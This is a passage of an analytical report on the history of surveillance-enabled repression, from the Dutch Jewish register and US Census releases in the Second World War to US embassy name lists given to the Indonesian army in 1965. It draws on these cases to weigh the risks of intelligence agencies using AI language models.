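# What the history of surveillance-enabled repression implies for AI use in intelligence work

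## What intelligence services do with data, and how it can serve repression

Surveillance-enabled repression is the use of records about people to find, imprison, expel or kill them because of their politics, religion or descent. Since the 1930s, foreign states and private companies have often supplied the governments that do this with census machinery, lists of suspects, communications equipment, police training and analysis software. The suppliers usually had their own aims, such as containing communism or making a sale, and they foresaw the repression, ignored it or failed to notice it. AI companies are now in a comparable position. They sell language models (AI systems that read and write text) to intelligence agencies, and they have to decide what conditions to attach.

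### Intelligence services and police

An intelligence service collects and analyses information about threats to a state so that other officials can decide what to do about them. *Making International Intelligence Cooperation Accountable* (Born, Leigh and Wills, 2015), a guide for oversight bodies, lists ministers, military commanders, police investigators and border agencies among those officials. The information comes from informants, the interception of messages (signals intelligence) and many other sources, including public ones. A service may watch one person, and it may also gather the communications or records of many people without first selecting individuals, which is called bulk collection.

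Police officers gather evidence for a trial, where the accused can contest it. Intelligence is seldom contested in this way, and Born and colleagues describe it as typically fragmentary and sometimes wrong. They therefore think it bad practice for an intelligence service to arrest people unless it has a clear law enforcement mandate. Some services do have one, such as Norway's Police Security Service, which is in effect a security police.

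A foreign intelligence service collects information on other states and on people abroad, who usually have less legal protection against it than citizens at home. But it can also collect the messages of citizens who write to foreigners. American law has special rules for this situation, and Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that the use of language models is eroding them.

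All of this describes services under democratic control. In non-democratic states, according to Born and colleagues, the services exist mainly to protect whoever is in power. They rarely answer to an independent overseer, and some use torture as a standard procedure. The guide also warns that established democracies have violated human rights in their intelligence work, so a partner's form of government is not enough to judge whether it deserves trust.

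### Liaison, and why services want it

Intelligence liaison is ongoing cooperation between the services of different states, including the exchange of information, training and equipment. It works largely by barter. A big service may give a small one equipment and training in return for information, or for surveillance carried out on its behalf. In this report, an "allied regime" is any government that receives support through such a partnership, whatever its form of rule.

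Intelligence services share a lot with foreign partners. In 2013 the head of France's foreign intelligence service said it had more than 200 such partners, and according to one estimate cited by Born and colleagues, cooperating services supplied as much as 60% of the CIA's intelligence product during the Cold War. Liaison officers posted in each other's capitals still handle much of this exchange by talking and writing up what they heard. Very close partners sometimes let each other search their databases directly. The British government has acknowledged that GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, could do this with raw data from its American equivalent, the National Security Agency (NSA).

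Intelligence services share everything from general assessments of a region to the identity, whereabouts and movements of a particular person. Details about individuals are the kind of information that can get someone arrested, and they are also what services guard most closely.

No service can cover every threat with its own staff, and local partners have languages, contacts and access that outsiders lack. Shared intelligence has helped prevent terrorist attacks, and American military imagery helped prosecutors at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia build cases against war criminals. Refusing to use a partner's information can also lead to deaths. A bomb destroyed Air India flight 182 in June 1985, killing 329 people. Indian intelligence had already told its Canadian counterparts about the Sikh militant group responsible. The Canadians did not rely on the information, partly because they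 believed India was exaggerating, and an inquiry later counted this among the failures that let the bombing happen.

The fullest defence of intelligence sharing concerns the Five Eyes, the signals intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Von Stein and Miner (2023), in *Forging a Democratic Decision Advantage*, trace the alliance from informal Anglo-American exchanges in 1940 through a 1943 agreement to the UKUSA Agreement of 1946. They report that people who used Allied intercepts credited the intercepts with shortening the Second World War and saving hundreds of thousands of lives, though they accept that nobody can measure this precisely. Byman (2025) complains that the United States still shares too little because its officials often mark material as closed to foreigners by default, even when it reveals no sensitive source or method.

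These arguments are good, but they are strongest for democracies with common enemies. Born and colleagues trace most of the legal and ethical problems to what Western officials call "non-traditional partners", services in the Middle East, Africa and Asia with which Western services had little history of cooperation before the campaign against jihadist terrorism.

### Conditions on what the recipient may do

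A service that hands over information loses full control of it at that moment. Three devices are supposed to make up for the loss.

Under originator control, also known as the third-party rule, the service that first supplied the information decides whether to allow onward transfer. Onward transfer means passing information, tools or results to someone outside the original exchange. The public seldom sees the rule in writing, but Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* identifies it in a 1961 security agreement between the United States and Britain.

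A caveat is a condition that the sender attaches to a piece of intelligence. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service has used one that forbids the recipient to pass a document on without the Service's consent. Another, included in case the recipient takes legal action against the person concerned, is worded more softly: "our Service trusts that the individual will be fairly treated". In it, the Service also asks the recipient not to use Canadian information to support a detention or prosecution without formal consultation.

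An assurance is the recipient government's promise about how it will treat a person or use information, for example that a suspect will not face the death penalty. Born and colleagues rate assurances above caveats because the recipient has to commit itself explicitly and in writing. But demanding one suggests distrust, so services are reluctant to ask often.

The sender can rarely check whether a partner has kept to either. If it learns of a breach, the usual penalty is to share less intelligence in future, and a sender that needs the partner will hesitate to impose it.

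Originator control can also limit oversight, because a parliamentary committee that counts as a third party cannot see what foreign services supplied. The EU Fundamental Rights Agency's report *Surveillance by intelligence services* (2017) found that this applied to most parliamentary committees, including those of Spain, France and the United Kingdom. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service's *United States Foreign Intelligence Relationships* notes that foreign agencies with ties to American intelligence have often escaped congressional oversight. Some European states have begun to give their overseers full access. The EU agency's discussion of *Oversight of international intelligence cooperation* welcomes this change, arguing that a well-supervised service is a more reliable partner.

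### How a record becomes an arrest

Data can lead to repression through five steps.

1. Collecting: someone gathers the raw material. At Bad Aibling in Bavaria, Germany's foreign intelligence service intercepted communications using thousands of search terms that the NSA had provided.
2. Registering: someone puts the material in order, so that anyone with access can look up a person or a group. The South American military governments that joined in Operation Condor in the 1970s set up a central data bank for their pursuit of the left.
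3. Selecting names: an official or a program picks out individuals for watching, arrest or killing, and the result is a target list. The Canadian federal police wrongly described Maher Arar, a Canadian-Syrian citizen, as an Islamic extremist with suspected links to al-Qaeda.
4. Passing them on: the names go to another body, often in another country. The Canadian police gave their description of Arar to the American authorities without proper caveats.
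5. Acting on them: the recipient detains, deports, tortures or kills. In 2002 the American authorities sent Arar to Syria, where military intelligence held him incommunicado for ten months and tortured him.

The first two steps occur not only in repression but in any population data system (one that records a whole population or a defined part of it), such as a census or a tax register. The steps can also be far apart in time. Services do not routinely delete what partners send them, and a file that was harmless under one government can become grounds for arrest under the next. Born and colleagues see diplomacy with the new regime as the only practical way to manage that danger.

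The Arar case also makes it harder to separate safe partners from unsafe ones. Canada and the United States are both members of the Five Eyes, and they shared the false description of Arar before he reached a Syrian prison.

A supplier can contribute at any step. One that sells sorting equipment is further removed from the arrest than one that delivers names, and can more plausibly claim ignorance. But its help may last longer, because the recipient can keep using the equipment to produce new lists of names.

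### What AI does at these steps

Intelligence agencies have for some time had more material than their staff can read. In *The ethical problems of ‘intelligence–AI’*, Bellaby (2024) presents AI as a solution, and he sees the ethical problem as arising when AI is combined with the intelligence community's reach, secrecy and coercive power.

How far intelligence agencies have gone in using AI is hard to establish. Privacy International, a British campaign group, spent a year on the question for the United Kingdom, where nobody can use freedom of information law to question the intelligence agencies. The results came out on 3 November 2026, and the firm findings rest mainly on what officials have chosen to disclose. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* recounts that in 2024 the then heads of the CIA and MI6 (Britain's foreign intelligence service) said their agencies used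 AI to summarise, generate ideas and find key information in large bodies of data, and were training it to test the secrecy of their own operations. The same essay cites a 2021 *Financial Times* report that Amazon's cloud business had a contract to host data for the British agencies, which shows capacity but not how the agencies use it.

The rest is inference. Privacy International's essay *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?* explains that the group's researchers extrapolated from British police forces and from intelligence agencies in other countries. They think it likely that Britain's agencies analyse personal data from several sources together, map relationships, track and predict movements, identify targets, and use sentiment analysis, which estimates from a text how its writer feels about something. The full report, which has the same main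 title, adds translation and profiling, and acknowledges relying on limited public information and on assumptions about what the tools can do.

New Zealand offers better evidence, though for two much smaller services. Its inspector-general of intelligence examined the domestic security service and the signals intelligence bureau from the inside and wrote a classified report. The public summary, *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026), states that neither agency had let AI make decisions or relied on its outputs to make them. They used it to speed up slow work, such as sorting large or unstructured data for human analysts. But Horsley found that guidance on AI was spread across the agencies' document systems, and saw a risk that vital information would be hard to find as the number of tools grew.

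| Use of AI | Step it chiefly serves | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising, finding key information | Registering | Heads of the CIA and MI6 disclosed it in 2024 |
| Sorting data for human analysts | Registering | Horsley found it in New Zealand |
| Translation | Registering | Privacy International infers it for the UK |
| Linking records from several sources | Registering | Privacy International infers it for the UK |
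| Mapping relationships, sentiment analysis, profiling | Selecting names | Privacy International infers it for the UK |
| Tracking and predicting movement | Selecting names, acting | Privacy International infers it for the UK |
| Identifying targets | Selecting names | Privacy International infers it for the UK |

So the evidence is weakest for the most dangerous uses. The documented uses save reading time, while the uses that would produce a target list are, for Britain, a reasonable guess by an organisation that campaigns against surveillance. The lack of evidence offers little reassurance, because the secrecy behind it would hide a harmful program as well as a harmless one, and the agencies are exempt from several of the legal safeguards that bind other public bodies.

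Faster reading also lets a service follow more people closely. A shortage of analysts used to limit that number, whatever the law allowed. Privacy International expects the agencies to move from investigating known threats to predicting unknown ones. That would bring many more people under scrutiny, including more innocent people, because automated selection produces false alarms.

### Judging a supplier

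Evidence that a regime received help and later killed people does not prove that the help contributed to the killings. The first step is to establish exactly what the supplier handed over, because a recipient has little left to do if it was given a list of names, but a great deal if it was given a training course or a tabulating machine.

What the supplier knew at the time also matters. For cooperation that leads to detention and interrogation, Born and colleagues place the legal line at what a service knew, or ought to have known, about its partner's methods. "Ought to have known" is a demanding standard, because reports by the United Nations, foreign ministries and reputable human rights groups are available to anyone, including companies that sell equipment.

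Claims about the harm need the same care. It matters whether documents or witnesses connect particular victims to the specific thing supplied, or whether the harm and the supply merely occurred in the same country in the same years.

The hardest point to settle is usually whether the harm would have happened anyway. A police state with its own informers and card files might have found its victims without help, but outside help may have let it work faster or reach people it would otherwise have missed. Defenders of intelligence sharing face the same difficulty when they count the lives it saved, so it would be unfair to demand proof from only one side.

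The last question is which safeguard took effect. A safeguard is any rule, institution, technical limit or individual act meant to stop intelligence or tools from serving repression. A caveat that the recipient ignored did not take effect, but an official's refusal to send a file did, even if no rule required it. Born and colleagues rely heavily on such people because a service's officers are present when the critical decisions are made, and ministers and overseers are not.

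## Population registers and punched cards, 1933 to 1945

Most governments count their people for ordinary reasons such as taxation, schooling and public health. Between 1933 and 1945, several used these records to find people they meant to intern, deport or kill. The data came mainly from statistical offices and, in Germany, from the subsidiary of an American company. Many historians think careful registration contributed to the high death rate among Jews in the Netherlands. That claim deserves a close test, because Belgium and France also registered their Jews and a much smaller share of them were killed.

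### Four kinds of help from a statistical office

Seltzer and Anderson (2001), in *The Dark Side of Numbers*, collected ten cases in which population data contributed to a major human rights abuse, or in which statisticians tried to build a system that would very probably have done so. Six of the ten belong to the Holocaust. Seltzer, a statistician, and Anderson, a historian, distinguish four kinds of help:

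- Macrodata are totals for large areas, such as a province or a big city. Offices usually publish them anyway, and they are of little use in the field.
- Mesodata are totals for very small areas, such as a village or a city block.
- Microdata are records that identify a person, by name and address or by number, as a member of a particular group.
- The fourth kind is everything else an office can lend, above all its staff and their expertise.

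Confidentiality rules usually protect only individual records. But even without names, a table of counts by block helps an officer planning a round-up decide which streets to close and how many men and lorries to send, and afterwards check whether he has missed anyone. Kenneth Prewitt, who ran the US Census Bureau from 1998 to 2001, says in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible* that such figures identify nobody but show the authorities which blocks to go to. Amsterdam's statistics office produced something similar in May 1941, a map of where the city's Jews lived, which the German teaching site Lernen aus der Geschichte reproduces.

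### The Dutch register

The Dutch built their population register in peacetime. In 1938 H. W. Methorst, director-general of the Central Bureau of Statistics, reported that it would follow each person "from cradle to grave", simplify the work of town halls and make new social research possible. Germany invaded in May 1940, and by early 1941 J. L. Lentz, Methorst's successor as head of population registration, had adapted the system to create special registers of Jews and of Roma and Sinti.

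*The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) explains how the Jewish register worked. In January 1941 Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who governed the country for Hitler, ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register. Hardly anyone refused. About 160,800 people filled in the forms, and the Germans classed 140,001 of them as Jews. Clerks copied the answers onto the cards in each municipal register and sent the forms to Lentz's inspectorate in The Hague. Staff there, helped by 25 typists from the Jewish Council, made two copies of a separate card index of Jews. One copy went to the German office that chose whom to send to the transit camp at Westerbork.

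The index took months to make, which was too slow for the German security police. From January 1941 they ordered municipalities, province by province, to hand over lists of their Jewish inhabitants, and demanded lists again in 1942. Transports from Westerbork to the death camps began in mid-July 1942. Identity cards also made escape harder, because they showed who was Jewish and were difficult to forge.

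About 73% of the Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. Seltzer and Anderson see professional zeal and bureaucratic opportunism in Lentz's conduct, and they found that these motives mattered more than ideology or fear in most of the twentieth-century cases they studied.

### How much the register contributed

Besides the national death rates, Seltzer and Anderson rely on an argument about refugees that now looks doubtful. They report that Jews who had fled to the Netherlands from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and they think the best explanation is that the refugees avoided registration. But the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum counts some 25,000 refugees from the German Reich among the people who registered. Croes also found no nationwide difference in survival between Jews of German and Dutch nationality, although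 his figures come from the registration lists and so leave out anyone who stayed off them.

*Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden* (The importance of registering Jews for their destruction; Tammes, 2009) offers a broader test, comparing 21 areas that Germany occupied or that collaborated with it. Where registration came before deportation, the share of Jews killed ranged from 18% in Bulgaria to 92% in Kavala, a Greek town under Bulgarian rule. Of the four areas without registration, Denmark lost few of its Jews, but the other three lost at least 90%. The death rate tended to rise as registration became less complete, though the trend was too weak to rule out chance (p = 0.196).

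Mass murder did not require a register. In the Baltic states, Ukraine and Belarus, the killers shot most of their victims in or near their home towns, often after forcing them into ghettos, and local collaborators could point out who was Jewish. Tammes also concludes that registration by itself had no significant effect. His comparison is less convincing here because it combines shootings in the East with deportations from the West, where the Germans had to find people scattered through large cities and bring them to trains. A card index may have been useful for deportations even though the shootings did not require one.

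Belgium and France are better comparisons, and registration differed less there than death rates did. Every Belgian municipality took part in registration, and Antwerp hired forty extra staff to keep its Jewish register up to date. In France, the Paris police maintained a file continuously, while provincial records were patchier. Within Belgium, 65% of Antwerp's Jews died, compared with 37% in Brussels. The historian Lieven Saerens attributes the gap partly to earlier and more exact registration in Antwerp, but others point out that Antwerp's police were also more willing to help with arrests.

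Later historians have offered several other explanations for the Dutch death rate:

- J. C. H. Blom points to the occupation regime. Committed Nazis, many of them Austrian, ran the Netherlands through a civil administration, whereas Belgium and France were under military rule. Even so, he gives most weight to the efficiency of the Dutch bureaucracy, including its register.
- Bob Moore adds that many Jews lacked money or a safe place to hide, and that organised resistance came too late for most of them.
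- Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller stress deception. Violent pressure in Belgium drove Jews into hiding early, while the Germans in the Netherlands kept up the hope of exemptions.
- Croes himself emphasises the hunt for people in hiding. He estimates that the police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 hidden Jews in the Netherlands and at most 8,240 in Belgium, out of hidden populations of roughly similar size.

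Croes also compares municipalities within the Netherlands. They registered Jews in much the same way, yet 52% of the Jews of Enschede survived, compared with only 19% in Winterswijk, another town in the east. Survival was lower where more of the local police were pro-German. He infers that registration made persecution easier but did not guarantee its success. That seems right, though registration could still have raised the death rate in both towns even if it cannot explain the difference between them.

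The register most likely aided deportation, probably a good deal, because the other conditions for deportation were also present. Nobody has established how many of the dead would have lived without the register.

### The US Census Bureau and Japanese Americans

In the United States, the obstacle was a 1929 law that allowed the Census Bureau to use people's answers only for statistics and to show individual returns only to its own sworn employees. The law also barred anyone from using the answers "to the detriment of the person or persons to whom such information relates". It was enforced at least once, in 1930, when the Attorney General stopped another federal agency from obtaining the names and addresses of women in Rochester, New York.

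Anderson and Seltzer, in *Discussion* (2006), reconstruct how the promise failed. In late 1939 the Justice Department and military intelligence proposed giving the FBI, the army and the navy access to individual census returns. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, had complained of flat refusals from the Census Bureau, including one in a case about a Japanese American. The census director, William Austin, led the opposition, and the administration dropped the plan early in 1940, partly because it might have discouraged people from answering that year's census.

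The administration forced Austin to retire in early 1941. Within days of taking over as head of the statistical office, his successor, J. C. Capt, was working to repeal its confidentiality rule. He supported a bill that stalled in the House, and after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941 he proposed an executive order. When that failed too, he arranged an amendment to the Second War Powers Act, which Congress passed in March 1942.

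The Bureau was helping before the law changed. Two days after Pearl Harbor, it issued the first of several special releases on people of Japanese ancestry. In January 1942 it gave the military on the West Coast counts by census tract (a neighbourhood of a few thousand people). It also supplied maps with counts by block. From late February, Calvert Dedrick, one of its most senior statisticians, worked in San Francisco on the removal itself. Capt telegraphed him not to let "old Bureau habits, precedents, and practices" get in the way, and reminded him that the Bureau should receive public recognition for its work.

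The US government removed more than 100,000 people of Japanese descent from their homes and held most of them in camps for years. Some of its own security officials had seen no need for this. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover thought nobody had made the security case for mass removal, and a naval intelligence officer who had studied the community independently reached the same view.

For decades the U.S. Census Bureau maintained that it had never released names. In 2007 Anderson and Seltzer found documents that disproved this (Scientific American, *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*). On 4 August 1943 the Treasury Secretary asked for the name and location of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, and the Bureau supplied them within seven days. The official reason was a threat against President Roosevelt, made 17 months earlier by a man who had since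 been in hospital with schizophrenia.

Seltzer takes the speed of the reply as a sign that such requests were routine by then. That is plausible, but no document shows that the Bureau released names on the West Coast, where most of the removals took place. In *Comment on Article by Anderson and Seltzer*, a response to a later paper by the pair, Kincannon (2009) objects that they treat disorderly archives as evidence of conspiracy.

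The Bureau's better-documented help consisted of mesodata and expertise, and it probably broke no law. Fienberg, in *Discussion* (2006), accepts that there was no evidence of a direct violation but calls the Bureau's conduct unethical by today's standards. The census figures made the removal faster and easier to plan, but it would most likely have gone ahead without them, since the President had ordered it and the army had the means.

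Congress restored confidentiality in 1947. It removed most of the remaining legal authority to release individual records only in 1976, according to *The Missing History of the Disclosure of Individual Responses* (Anderson, 2022).

### Dehomag and its American parent

Punched cards made large counts much faster. A clerk recorded facts about a person by punching holes in fixed positions on a card, and a machine read and sorted the cards by whichever fact the operator chose. Herman Hollerith devised the system for the American census, and his firm later became IBM. IBM's German subsidiary was Deutsche Hollerith-Maschinen Gesellschaft, or Dehomag.

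Drawing on Edwin Black's *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), the journalist Timandra Harkness writes in *Technology is Not the Problem* (2025) that Dehomag won a very large contract for the German census of 1933, within months of Hitler taking power. That census sorted people by religion as well as by age, sex and occupation. The German state later used punched cards to track raw materials, weapons and railway wagons, and some concentration camps had their own Hollerith machines, with codes for each category of prisoner.

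IBM had owned 90% of Dehomag since 1922, though the German founder, Willy Heidinger, still ran it. IBM's president, Thomas Watson, met Hitler in Berlin in 1937 and accepted a medal from the German government. He returned it in June 1940. After the tense negotiations that followed, IBM kept its majority stake but gave up detailed knowledge of Dehomag's work. Watson could therefore reclaim the machines after the war and deny knowing how the Germans had used them.

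This defence is weak for the 1930s. Persecution of the Jews was public policy by 1937, so a supplier of census equipment had reason to ask what the religion column was for. It is harder to say what IBM's managers in New York knew during the war, because they had accepted an arrangement that kept them from finding out.

Black's critics dispute how far the killing depended on the machines more than whether Dehomag supplied them. One test is the German census of 1939, which the historians Götz Aly and Karl Heinz Roth suspected officials had used to draw up transport lists in early 1941. Gudrun Exner and Peter Schimany, whose work Tammes cites, doubt this because clerks had not yet transferred the addresses to a card system and many addresses were out of date. They think summary tables from the census did help officials plan the transports.

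They are disputing Aly and Roth, but their argument also weakens any claim that punched cards routinely produced the names of victims. Two other facts weaken that claim too. People whom the SS murdered on arrival at a camp never entered its card system, and in the Netherlands typists had helped to make the index that the Germans used to select deportees. It is fairly clear what Dehomag supplied, and its machines surely made the German state more efficient, but evidence linking a machine to a particular death is usually missing. The same gap in the evidence appeared decades later in the dispute over IBM's computers in South Africa.

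### Hiding, destroying and not collecting records

The American case shows how much a confidentiality law can depend on one official. The law's text was the same under Austin and Capt, but only Austin defended it. Such a law is even weaker in an occupied country, because the occupier can override it.

Some people tried to keep the records from the Germans. In Denmark, Jewish community leaders moved their files to public archives on 8 September 1943, nine days before German soldiers raided their offices. About 7,200 of Denmark's roughly 8,000 Jews escaped to Sweden. The missing files helped, as did a leak of the German plan and the people who provided boats. In Athens, the retreating Italians destroyed the lists, and Rabbi Elia Barzilai and the community's leaders refused to draw up new ones. The Germans then ordered Jews to register in person at the synagogue, and in March 1944 deported Jews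 from the city.

The best-known attack on a population register took place in Amsterdam on 27 March 1943. Members of the Dutch resistance, dressed as policemen, entered the register and set off explosives that destroyed part of the card files. The Germans executed twelve men for it. By then the deportation trains had been running for eight months, and the Germans had their own copy of the Jewish index. The attack could still help people living on forged papers, because officials checked suspect identity cards against the register.

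René Carmille's role is harder to judge. Carmille, a French army official and an enthusiast for punched cards, founded the Vichy government's statistical service in 1941. He proposed a national census with a column to mark Jews, and he offered to process the forms from a separate Jewish census. Some 140,000 of these forms began to reach him in 1942, but he never produced a unified register from them. The Gestapo arrested him in February 1944, and he died in Dachau in January 1945.

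Harkness presents this as deliberate sabotage by a member of the Resistance, and repeats a story that he disabled the machines so that they could not punch the Jewish column. Seltzer and Anderson place him among the officials whose professional ambitions put vulnerable people at further risk. Both accounts can be partly true, since he offered to build a dangerous system and then failed to deliver it, quite possibly on purpose. Either way, his delay cannot explain much of France's lower death rate, because the Paris police had their own working file.

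A government can also choose not to collect the data. France had not asked about religion in a census since 1872, and when the Germans arrived nobody knew how many Jews lived in the country. This delayed the occupiers somewhat, but compulsory registration filled most of the gap within a year. Jews had to declare themselves, and one official suspected that about a tenth had not. In the Netherlands, by contrast, the personal cards already existed and needed only one more entry.

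The strongest argument against collecting data is that they outlast the government that collected them. Methorst built his register for the Dutch government, and Seyss-Inquart's occupation administration took it over. Italy's Fascist government counted the country's Jews in 1938, and the Germans used a register developed from that count when they occupied Italy in 1943. In Rwanda, Belgian colonial officials used a population register to fix people's identity as Hutu or Tutsi in the 1930s. The system remained in place after independence, and the organisers of the 1994 genocide used it to plan killings. Biometric records in Afghanistan later raised the same problem.

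### The safeguards that Seltzer and Anderson recommend

Seltzer and Anderson group the available protections into five kinds and are frank about their limits.

| Safeguard | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Not collecting or keeping sensitive facts | The Netherlands removed religion from its census and register after the war | Nobody can be sure which fact will mark the next victims |
| Technical protection | Using samples, swapping answers between records, publishing only broad categories | The data become less useful |
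| Organisational separation | One survey kept the file that linked names to answers in a foreign country | Little protection against misuse of small-area figures |
| Confidentiality law | The American law of 1929 | Governments repeal or ignore it in a crisis |
| Professional ethics | Codes of national and international statistical societies | It works only if people are willing to invoke it |

Not collecting data has a further drawback, because some minorities want governments to count them so that they can prove discrimination. Seltzer and Anderson do not expect any of the five safeguards to stop a determined government. They argue that each one makes misuse harder, and that persecutors who lack the data they want will be less efficient, which may save lives. They also want statistical offices to investigate their own past, since silence about it causes mistrust.

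People still disagree about how far a supplier should judge its customers' purposes. Prewitt apologised in 2000 for the Bureau's part in the internment. But in *Statistics in the National Interest* (2006) he argues that a statistical agency cannot base its decisions to release data on whether the data might harm a group, because it would publish less and less. He considers preventing such harm a job for politics.

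A recent disclosure had prompted that debate. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security figures on Arab Americans by postal code. The department said it needed them to choose languages for airport signs, which Anderson and Seltzer call absurd. The figures were already public, and no round-up followed. Fienberg would still have declined to prepare the table. He would have told the department where to find the public file and that there were better sources for choosing airport signs.

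## Target lists and police aid given to allied governments, 1954 to 1975

During the Cold War, American officials gave some allied governments the names of political opponents, and gave others training, radios and filing systems that local police could use to find opponents themselves. The officials feared that communist parties would take power by election, coup or guerrilla war, and they wanted local forces to prevent it. The Office of Public Safety, a branch of the US foreign aid agency, ran most of the police aid from 1962 until Congress banned nearly all such aid in 1974.

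### The names from the Jakarta embassy

In 1965 Indonesia had the third-largest communist party in the world, the Partai Komunis Indonesia (PKI), with an estimated 3 million members. President Sukarno was close to it, and the army was its main rival. On the night of 30 September a group of officers, working with a handful of PKI leaders, kidnapped and killed six generals. Major General Suharto crushed the movement, blamed the whole PKI for it and set out to destroy the party.

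Robert Martens had been studying the PKI for the US embassy since 1963. In a 1991 interview published by ADST, an oral history archive of American diplomats, he said he had used the methods of a Kremlin-watcher, reading the communist press closely, visiting the party's bookshops about once a month, and keeping cards on who held which position. A few weeks after the generals died, an aide to Adam Malik, a minister allied with Suharto, came to his house and asked for help. Martens gave him material from the cards.

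Kathy Kadane, a reporter for States News Service, first made this public in May 1990 in *Ex-agents say CIA compiled death lists for Indonesians* (Kadane, 1990). She had interviewed Martens, his superiors and several former CIA officers, and had found the aide, Tirta Kentjana Adhyatman, in Jakarta. He confirmed that Martens had given him thousands of names and that he had taken them to Malik, who sent them on to Suharto's headquarters. Martens told her he had delivered the names in batches over several months, starting at the top of the party. The names included members of provincial and city committees and leaders of the communist labour federation and of women's and youth groups.

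Kadane put the total at up to 5,000 names, based on officials' memories 25 years later. Joseph Lazarsky, a former deputy head of the CIA station in Jakarta, gave almost the same number for what he called the army's "shooting list", but it is unclear from his remarks whether he meant the embassy's list, the army's own or a combination of the two.

Embassy staff also used the lists to follow the purge, ticking off names as Suharto's headquarters told them who was dead or in custody. CIA analysts in Washington did the same, and by the end of January 1966 had concluded that the PKI's leadership no longer existed. Martens told Kadane, "I probably have a lot of blood on my hands", and added that this was "not all bad".

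A year later, in the ADST interview, he sounded different and insisted that he had never made a death list. He said he had given people who were fighting for their lives a description of the other side, all of it from published material, and did not know what effect it had. He compared himself to someone who kept data on the Nazi Party in the 1930s and discussed it with anti-Nazi Germans. That comparison leaves out that Martens gave the names to allies of an army that was already arresting and shooting the people listed.

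### The challenge to Kadane's reporting

In July 1990 the *New York Times* published *C.I.A. Tie Asserted in Indonesia Purge* (Wines, 1990), a critical examination of her story. Wines accepted that Martens had handed over names. The dispute was about who had approved it, whether the CIA had contributed and whether the names were of much use.

The transcripts of Kadane's interviews gave weaker evidence than her article that senior embassy officials had approved the release of the lists. Ambassador Marshall Green told her that he did not remember the matter, and then that he "wouldn't gainsay it". Jack Lydman, his deputy, answered "Oh, yes, absolutely" when she suggested that senior staff coordinated the release, but he later told Wines that he had not meant it. Edward Masters, Martens's immediate superior, said "We knew where the names were going", though he later denied that the army had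 used the lists to pick people up and kill them. Martens maintained that he had acted alone to avoid red tape.

The CIA men also contradicted each other. Lazarsky had told Kadane that the station contributed "quite a bit" to the lists, while his former chief, Hugh Tovar, denied giving Martens any classified information. FAIR, an American media watchdog, complained that the *Times* had ignored the story for almost two months and then given Kadane's sources a chance to retract their statements. The complaint is reasonable, since by July those sources knew how damaging their words were, but the transcript is still ambiguous.

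Better evidence came out in 2001, when the National Security Archive, a non-profit research institute in Washington, posted a State Department history that the CIA had been holding back. Blanton (2001), in *CIA Stalling State Department Histories*, highlights an August 1966 dispatch in which Green himself reported that Indonesian security authorities were apparently using an embassy list of top communist leaders. The embassy had removed its own name from the list. Green wrote that the authorities seemed to lack "even the simplest overt information" on the party leadership. In 1990 he had called Kadane's account "garbage". The dispatch shows that he knew of the handover within a year and thought the list was in use, though it does not prove that he approved the handover in advance.

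### What the embassy knew

In October 2017 the US government opened nearly 30,000 pages of the Jakarta embassy's files. The National Security Archive's *Newly Declassified U.S. Embassy Jakarta Files Detail Army Killings* (2017) presents 39 of these documents, which show what the embassy knew almost week by week.

In late October 1965 an assistant to Indonesia's attorney general told an American diplomat that the army had already executed many communists and that this "must be very closely held". In November the consulate in Surabaya passed on a missionary's report of 15,000 dead at Tulungagung in East Java. The consulate allowed that the report might be exaggerated but still concluded that a widespread slaughter was under way. At the end of that month, the embassy wrote in its weekly summary that many provinces were executing prisoners to solve the problem of feeding and housing them. In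 December an embassy officer, Mary Vance Trent, compiled a report on which leaders of the Indonesian Communist Party (PKI) were dead or under arrest, and another summary put the number killed at 100,000 or more.

The embassy also had reason to doubt the army's justification. A November cable quoted party members in Yogyakarta who had known nothing of the plot against the generals and were confused about what to do. Trent's report mentioned widespread falsification of confessions. In *Declassified files outline US support for 1965 Indonesia massacre* (Varagur, 2017), the historian John Roosa calls it remarkable that Green already knew in 1965 of the view that the plot was exaggerated, and found it credible.

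The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the death toll shows that the embassy's early reports were less certain. In the last week of October, American diplomats thought they might be watching the start of a guerrilla war, and they reported more communist terrorism. So Martens may have believed the outcome was still in doubt when he gave Malik's aide the first names. But he kept supplying names for months, and by late November everyone in the embassy must have known that communists in the army's hands were being killed.

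The record is still incomplete. Human Rights Watch's *Indonesia* (2017) points out that the release contained no CIA documents, which remained classified.

### How many people died

The embassy admitted in April 1966 that it did not know whether the true death toll was closer to 100,000 or to a million. It thought it wiser to err on the low side, especially with journalists. The CIA settled on 250,000 in 1968. Richard Howland, who had served in the embassy, later argued for 105,000, starting from totals that an Indonesian lieutenant colonel had given him. Those totals put the dead on Bali at 6,000, but the embassy had reported an estimate of 80,000 for the island in February 1966. *Down to the Very Roots* (Robinson, 2017) also gives about 80,000, so Howland's figure is probably much too low.

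Human Rights Watch says at least 500,000 people died, and possibly a million. The historian Robert Cribb, whose work Garlie (2026) follows in *From Aid to Atrocity*, thinks the evidence supports no estimate more precise than 200,000 to a million. The army also imprisoned as many as a million people.

### What the lists added

Even if all 5,000 listed people had died, they would have made up 2% of the CIA's total death count and 1% of the Human Rights Watch minimum, so most of the victims can't have been on Martens's cards.

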